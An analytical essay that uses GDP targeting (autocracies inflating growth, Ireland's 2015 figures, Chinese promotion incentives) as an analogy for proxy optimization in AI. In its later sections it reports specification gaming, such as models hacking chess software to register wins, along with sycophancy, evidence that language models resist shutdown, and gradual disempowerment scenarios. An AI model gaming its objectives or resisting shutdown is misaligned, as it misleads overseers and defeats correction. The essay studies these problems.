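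Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for exaggerated GDP growth worldwide by comparing official figures with satellite records of light at night. Light usually increases as an economy grows, and governments cannot alter the satellite records. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 4 percent would be reported as 5.4 percent.

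Autocracies might differ from democracies in other ways that affect how much light accompanies a given output. Martinez controlled for many such differences, but the timing of the discrepancy is stronger evidence of exaggeration. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018), found that the discrepancy was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had lost its eligibility for foreign aid. A government that qualifies for aid by being poor has a reason not to look richer, and loses that reason when the aid stops. Rulers' reasons for exaggerating also change with elections, which are unlikely to coincide with changes in a country's industries or power grid.

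GDP can also become misleading when nobody is trying to raise it. In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that Irish GDP had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015. A few multinational companies had moved patents and other intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries, largely for tax reasons. Sales that depended on those assets then counted towards Irish output, even where the factories and workers were abroad. Irish governments had designed their tax rules to attract such companies, but they wanted investment, jobs and revenue, not a higher GDP figure. A higher figure even cost them money, since contributions to the EU budget depend on national income.

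The Irish statisticians responded with another measure, modified gross national income, which excludes the profits of companies that have only moved their headquarters to Ireland and the depreciation of foreign-owned intellectual property and leased aircraft. For 2016 it came to about two-thirds of GDP. The firms affected GDP only as a by-product of pursuing lower taxes, so GDP's failure to track living standards is not in itself evidence that anyone was targeting GDP.

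### How Chinese officials are judged now

The Chinese leadership has itself concluded that rewarding GDP growth causes harm. The five-year plan that began in 2021 gave the GDP target less importance, and regulations issued in 2025 made local leaders accountable for environmental protection. In February 2026 the party began a five-month campaign to teach officials a "correct" understanding of performance. The campaign especially targeted provincial governors and mayors, Frank Chen reported in *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth, resetting mindsets* (2026). According to the Asia Society's *China 5* (2026), the party directed officials to prioritize social welfare, consumption and green development, and to stop debt-fuelled projects, vanity infrastructure and data manipulation.

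In April the government added carbon targets for provinces, with five main indicators and nine supporting ones. A province that misses one main indicator or three supporting ones in a year must propose corrections within 30 days, and the results go into its leaders' performance reviews. MERICS doubts that this will change much unless officials see colleagues in other provinces punished.

China still sets a target for GDP growth, which KPMG (2026) reports is 4.5 to 5 percent for 2026. An editorial in the state-run Global Times, *China's mid-year report is not only 'scorecard,' but also 'call to action'* (2026), compared first-half growth of 4.7 percent with that target. The Asia Society says GDP is easier to measure than most of the new aims. An official who has to satisfy several vague criteria and one precise one may well attend to the precise one first.

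### Whether anyone maximizes GDP

The main objection to describing whole societies as GDP optimizers is that nobody in them is trying to maximize GDP. Firms pursue profit, and a monopolist will cut output if that raises its profit. Households give up income to spend time with their children or retire early. Voters elect governments that restrict pollution, child labour and working hours, even when the restrictions reduce output.

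Kuznets made this objection in 1946. Right after noting that national income leaves out the burden of work, he warned against assuming that a high national income is all a nation wants or the main motive in its economy. He pointed out that working hours had fallen, and that countries had restricted immigration even though more workers would have produced more. Some businessmen had also chosen not to compete harder, though doing so might have earned them more. He concluded that "definite limits are set upon a maximum net product", and that societies had given up income to reduce costs that nobody could measure.

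Shorter hours are Kuznets's best example, since workers gain leisure directly. The other two are less clear. Immigration limits reduce a country's total output but not necessarily its output per person, and they do nothing for the people they keep out. Firms that avoid competing with each other may do so at their customers' expense. His examples show that societies stop short of maximum output, which was all he claimed, but not that they stop where welfare is highest.

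The usual reply is that competition can push people towards more output even if no central planner wants it. Suppose two mayors are competing for one post, and the party will promote whichever of them reports faster growth. Each can borrow money to build a road that few people will use. If only one builds, he gets the post. If both build, their chances are even, as they would be if neither had built, but both towns are in debt. Each mayor therefore does better by building, whatever the other does, and the residents who will repay the loans have no say. As the hours-of-work example requires, the mayors gain from output while other people bear the cost.

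States can be in a similar position. A larger economy can support a larger army, so a government that would accept slower growth for the sake of leisure or clean air may fear falling behind a rival. The OECD ministers set their target at the height of the Cold War, and they ended their communiqué by looking forward to "a sound expanding free world economy". But countries under this pressure still have a good deal of choice. The French work far fewer hours than Americans and, by Jones and Klenow's estimate, live almost as well, yet France remains a major power. Military rivalry also pushes states to produce particular things, such as weapons and advanced technology, more than to raise GDP as a whole.

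The reply therefore works for Chinese local government, where officials compete for posts that a single party hands out, but it is much weaker for whole countries. Even China's central government did not simply maximize reported GDP, since it corrected the provinces' figures downwards for years and later tried to change what it rewarded. According to Ma, Xi Jinping needed more than a decade to establish a different principle, and carrying it out is still the harder task.

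### Harms from targeting and omissions from the measure

The best-documented harm from targeting GDP is that the figures become less reliable. Chinese local figures and the growth rates autocracies report are least reliable where officials have the most to gain from raising them. Inflated figures don't directly make anyone poorer, but a government that believes them may respond too late to a slowdown.

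Wasteful building, local debt and the seizure of farmland harm people directly. There is fairly good evidence that promotion incentives contributed to them, though nobody has shown how much of the waste would have occurred without those incentives. Local governments everywhere build some things few people use, and Chinese ones also depended on land sales for revenue.

GDP leaves out the damage from pollution, and targeting GDP accounts for only part of that damage. Factories pollute whether or not anyone has a growth target. But researchers have found that emissions fell in Chinese cities after the government gave the environment more weight in officials' promotions, though the change may also have slowed growth. This suggests the earlier incentives had made pollution worse.

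Statisticians would leave unpaid housework, the distribution of income and the unpleasantness of work out of GDP even if nobody had ever tried to raise it. These omissions are good reasons not to read GDP as a measure of welfare, but they are not evidence that anyone sacrificed leisure or equality to increase it. Evidence of that would be a case in which, for example, a government lengthened working hours to meet a growth target. In most OECD countries, working hours fell during the decade of the 50 percent target.

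## What the GDP case shows about AI objectives

Writers on AI often use GDP as a familiar example of a proxy that leaves out much of what people want. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth uses it to explain a problem with AI objectives. Neth writes that "We care about welfare but measure GDP", in a list that also pairs education with test scores and health with step counts. Neth later argues that maximizing a proxy tends to end badly, and that this counts against policies "focused exclusively on increasing GDP". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the stronger claim that AI could make GDP itself a worse proxy. They describe a future economy, run largely by AI systems, in which GDP keeps growing but the growth is "increasingly disconnected from human needs and preferences".

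The problem with AI objectives is easiest to see in specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies its literal objective without producing the result its designers wanted. In a well-known early example, an AI system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites a more recent experiment in which researchers told AI models to win against a chess program. When the program looked too strong to beat with legal moves, models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win. The closest equivalent in the GDP case is a provincial statistics bureau in China reporting growth that never happened.

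### The argument in three premises

The argument from GDP to AI runs as follows:

1. The objective leaves out things that matter.
2. Optimizing such an objective hard enough sacrifices what it leaves out.
3. Developers train AI systems on objectives of this kind, and training optimizes them harder than any government pursues GDP.

If all three are true, AI systems could do more damage to what their objectives leave out than societies have done by pursuing GDP.

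Few people dispute the first premise. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a common pattern of "omitting something from the objective that you do actually care about". Chatbot developers, for example, train their models partly on human ratings of answers. Those ratings are a proxy for the quality of the answers, and Neth points out that models become sycophantic because users like it.

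The second premise needs more support, because people can leave something out of an objective and still get it. A shopper who compares only prices, for example, may still buy good food.

### When maximizing a proxy does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the second premise with a mathematical model. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only some combinations of attributes are feasible, and each attribute has a minimum value. She can change the world only through a robot, and she gives it a proxy for U that depends on fewer than L attributes. The robot then keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as is feasible.

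In their example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the amounts of these four attributes. The squares of the amounts can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure. The numbers below show one path the system could take if no amount can fall below zero.

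| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises all the way, but utility rises and then falls below its starting point, much as welfare did in the hours-of-work example.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little more, use the freed resources for something in the proxy, and score higher. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two further assumptions. The first, which they call compactness, is roughly that changing the world too far in any direction makes it infeasible or undesirable, which is usually true when each attribute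 brings diminishing returns. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Neth objects that compactness is the wrong condition. Suppose utility is x + y, neither x nor y can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing x alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. Someone who started with 3 of each falls from a utility of 6 to 4.25, but someone who started with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why only the first ends in harm. It also excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although maximizing a proxy can do harm in those cases too.

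Neth proposes two conditions instead. Under Minimal Balance, the best feasible state always has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it might still improve on the present. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would have.

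GDP probably meets the stronger condition. If people had only the minimum leisure they could survive on, or the dirtiest air they could survive, no feasible amount of output would make up for it. But both proofs concern the end point of optimization, not how soon harm begins. The model also keeps the set of feasible states fixed, whereas new technology has allowed countries to produce more while their people live longer. The second premise is therefore convincing for a proxy that someone maximizes without limit, but it does not show that every increase in optimization pressure does harm.

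For the third premise, Neth gives two reasons to expect more trouble from AI than from other uses of proxies. Developers apply heavy optimization pressure in training and are likely to apply more as computing power grows. A system that people use all over the world also spreads the effects of a bad proxy much further than one person could.

Maier and colleagues qualify this premise, arguing that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because models have limited capacity, the training data are only a sample, and developers stop training before the optimum, often deliberately. They don't find this reassuring, because the model may then learn something that neither the objective nor the developer specified.

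Maier and colleagues also draw on recent mathematical work about the error in a proxy, the difference between the proxy and the goal. If very large errors are rarer than very good outcomes, the models that score highest are mostly good ones, and further optimization helps. If very large errors are more common, high scores increasingly reflect error, and further optimization can become useless or harmful. Nobody can measure the errors in advance, because that would require a precise statement of the goal. They consider the harmful case a plausible default, but the mathematics does not establish that.

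### Which failures GDP illustrates

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal. The paper does not discuss GDP, but most of the GDP cases fit these types.

| Type | How the proxy fails | GDP case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for errors in the score | Someone looking for the best place to live picks a country whose GDP overstates its living standards, as Ireland's does |
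| Extremal | The link seen in ordinary conditions no longer holds at extreme scores | No good example |
| Causal | The person who sets the goal raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal | A government builds roads that few people use to meet its own growth target |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the proxy | Local officials exaggerate growth to win promotion |

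The same road can be an example of two types of failure. If a mayor builds it to get promoted, the failure is adversarial, because the mayor's aims differ from those of the government that set the target.

The history of GDP offers no good example of extremal failure, because no country has pushed output anywhere near its maximum. The worker who puts in 12 hours instead of 8 is hypothetical. This is a serious gap in the analogy, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describes extremal failure, which is also a central fear about very capable AI. GDP is much better evidence of adversarial failure. It shows that people will exploit a measure when their careers depend on it, even if its designers never intended it as a target. The chess models also exploited a measure, by recording wins they hadn't earned through play.

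### How GDP differs from an AI objective

Statisticians designed GDP to describe an economy, and it changes behaviour only if somebody decides to act on it. The AI case is more worrying because a training algorithm adjusts a model towards its objective at every step. The best reply is that AI developers choose an objective for its effects and can test the resulting model before releasing it, whereas the designers of GDP had little reason to plan for people gaming it. This reply works less well for benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, because people can turn them into targets, as they can with GDP. Neth treats benchmarks as proxies for intelligence and thinks critics are often right to "move the goalposts" when a system passes one without the general ability it was meant to indicate.

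An economy also has no single optimizer, and conflicting interests keep its output well below the maximum. Training has no such conflict unless developers build it in, which again makes AI more worrying. Customers, courts and regulators can punish AI companies for a harmful product, but competition can weaken these restraints, as it did for the two mayors who both built roads. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight of AI to fall behind companies that do not.

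The comparison is more reassuring about revision. Governments have taken decades to change their measures and targets, while an AI developer can change an objective before the next round of training. In a second version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes she currently values most relative to the resources they require. She can keep improving her situation if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react.

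Whether revising an objective works therefore depends on how fast people can do it compared with how fast the system acts. Even a quick correction may come too late for an AI system that acts on a large scale within hours, though a slow one may be enough for an economy. Neth also objects that choosing the right attributes each time requires people to measure what they adopted a proxy to avoid measuring. He suggests the simpler rule of stopping optimization when things start to get worse. This still requires people to notice the decline and find its cause, and the AI system to let them switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though he says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

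The strongest reason for optimism is that GDP has tracked welfare closely across countries despite all it omits, which shows that an incomplete proxy can serve people well for a long time. But that record comes from moderate pressure to raise GDP, and utility also rose at first in the recommendation example. GDP may also have tracked welfare partly for a reason that does not apply to an AI objective. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states invested in schools partly because they needed educated workers to compete economically. Where production depends on people, even a government that cares only about output has some reason to look after them.

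### Why a dashboard does not carry over to training

Statisticians can publish a dashboard without weighting its indicators, but a training algorithm has to determine which of two answers to make more likely. Suppose one answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, and another scores 6 and 7. If the two scores count equally, the second answer wins 13 to 12. If helpfulness counts double, the first wins 20 to 19. The developer could instead set a minimum safety score and maximize helpfulness among the answers that meet it, but the choice of minimum would then determine how much helpfulness is given up for safety.

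Developers can also train for different objectives in turn. Maier and colleagues describe how a general-purpose model learns first from a large body of data, then from human feedback, then from safety training, with penalties for moving too far from the previous stage. This blends partly conflicting objectives, and the weight given to each still exists but is harder to see. Neth notes that machine-learning researchers already use several proxies. Doing so can make a system harder to game, but it doesn't help with features that none of the proxies measures.

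A dashboard is more useful after training, when people decide whether to release a model. They can look at each result separately and reject a model for a dangerous result in one area even if it scores well in others. This stops working if developers keep adjusting the model until every indicator looks good, because they are then optimizing for the dashboard itself.

### If output stops depending on human work

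Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies have served people fairly well because they depended on them as workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and most consumers earn their money by working. If AI systems replaced human labour, wages would shrink and people would have less influence over what firms produce. AI systems might also make more decisions about investment and suppliers. Eventually, firms could devote most economic activity to building computing infrastructure for AI operations that mean nothing to people.

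If data centres mainly served other AI systems, GDP could grow quickly without ever giving people more to consume. This shift would not be visible in GDP, because statisticians count a new data centre as investment whatever its purpose. The link between output and welfare was observed in economies that depended on human work, so this would be an extremal failure, a kind that GDP's history lacks.

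The standard economic counter-argument starts from the fact that all output is somebody's income. The income from machines goes to their owners and, through taxes, to governments. If AI tripled output while labour's share fell from 60 to 30 percent, total wages would still rise by half. Shareholders and pensioners would spend much of the rest on things they want, so production would still follow human preferences, though mainly those of people with capital. On this view the main danger is inequality, which governments can reduce through taxes or by spreading ownership. Kulveit and colleagues note that the debate has often focused on AI concentrating power in a small group of people, and cite work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz.

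They accept that people could stay well off through ownership or redistribution, but doubt that people would stay in control. Owners may be unable to oversee systems that act too fast and on too large a scale, and some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Redistribution would make citizens depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. They compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

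*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI will progress without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because a collapse in consumer spending would take away most firms' customers and could cut off the money for further AI development. The economic counter-argument is stronger as long as people have enforceable rights over AI systems and their profits. It does less to show whether those rights would last, which is the main point in dispute.

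Labour's share of income in the United States is at a record low, according to the official estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In *A new low for American workers*, Crosby (2026) reports that the series began in 1947 and that the share was still 63.9 percent in early 2000. The measure compares workers' compensation with the value added by nonfarm businesses, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, though some news reports describe it as a share of GDP or national income.

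Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This figure comes from the Commerce Department and covers the whole economy. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show a fall from one quarter to the next.

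The figures also don't show that AI caused the decline in labor's share. Federal Reserve official Barr said the share began to fall in 2001, in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). That was about two decades before today's language models came into wide use. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) lists globalization and weaker unions as explanations alongside automation. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would probably be rising very fast. It rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

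A smaller labour share does not necessarily mean lower pay, since workers can receive a smaller part of a larger total. The figures also cannot show whether GDP has become a worse guide to welfare, because the income that workers did not receive still went to somebody. They do cast doubt on a 2025 claim by Kulveit and colleagues that labour's share of US GDP had stayed close to 60 percent for over a century. Their paper used a different data series, but labour's share in the official business figures has fallen by 11 percentage points since 2000, which is hard to call stable.

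Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much these systems spend without supervision. These figures would help test their argument, because a fall in labour's share doesn't by itself show whether the income went to landlords, patent holders or the owners of AI systems.
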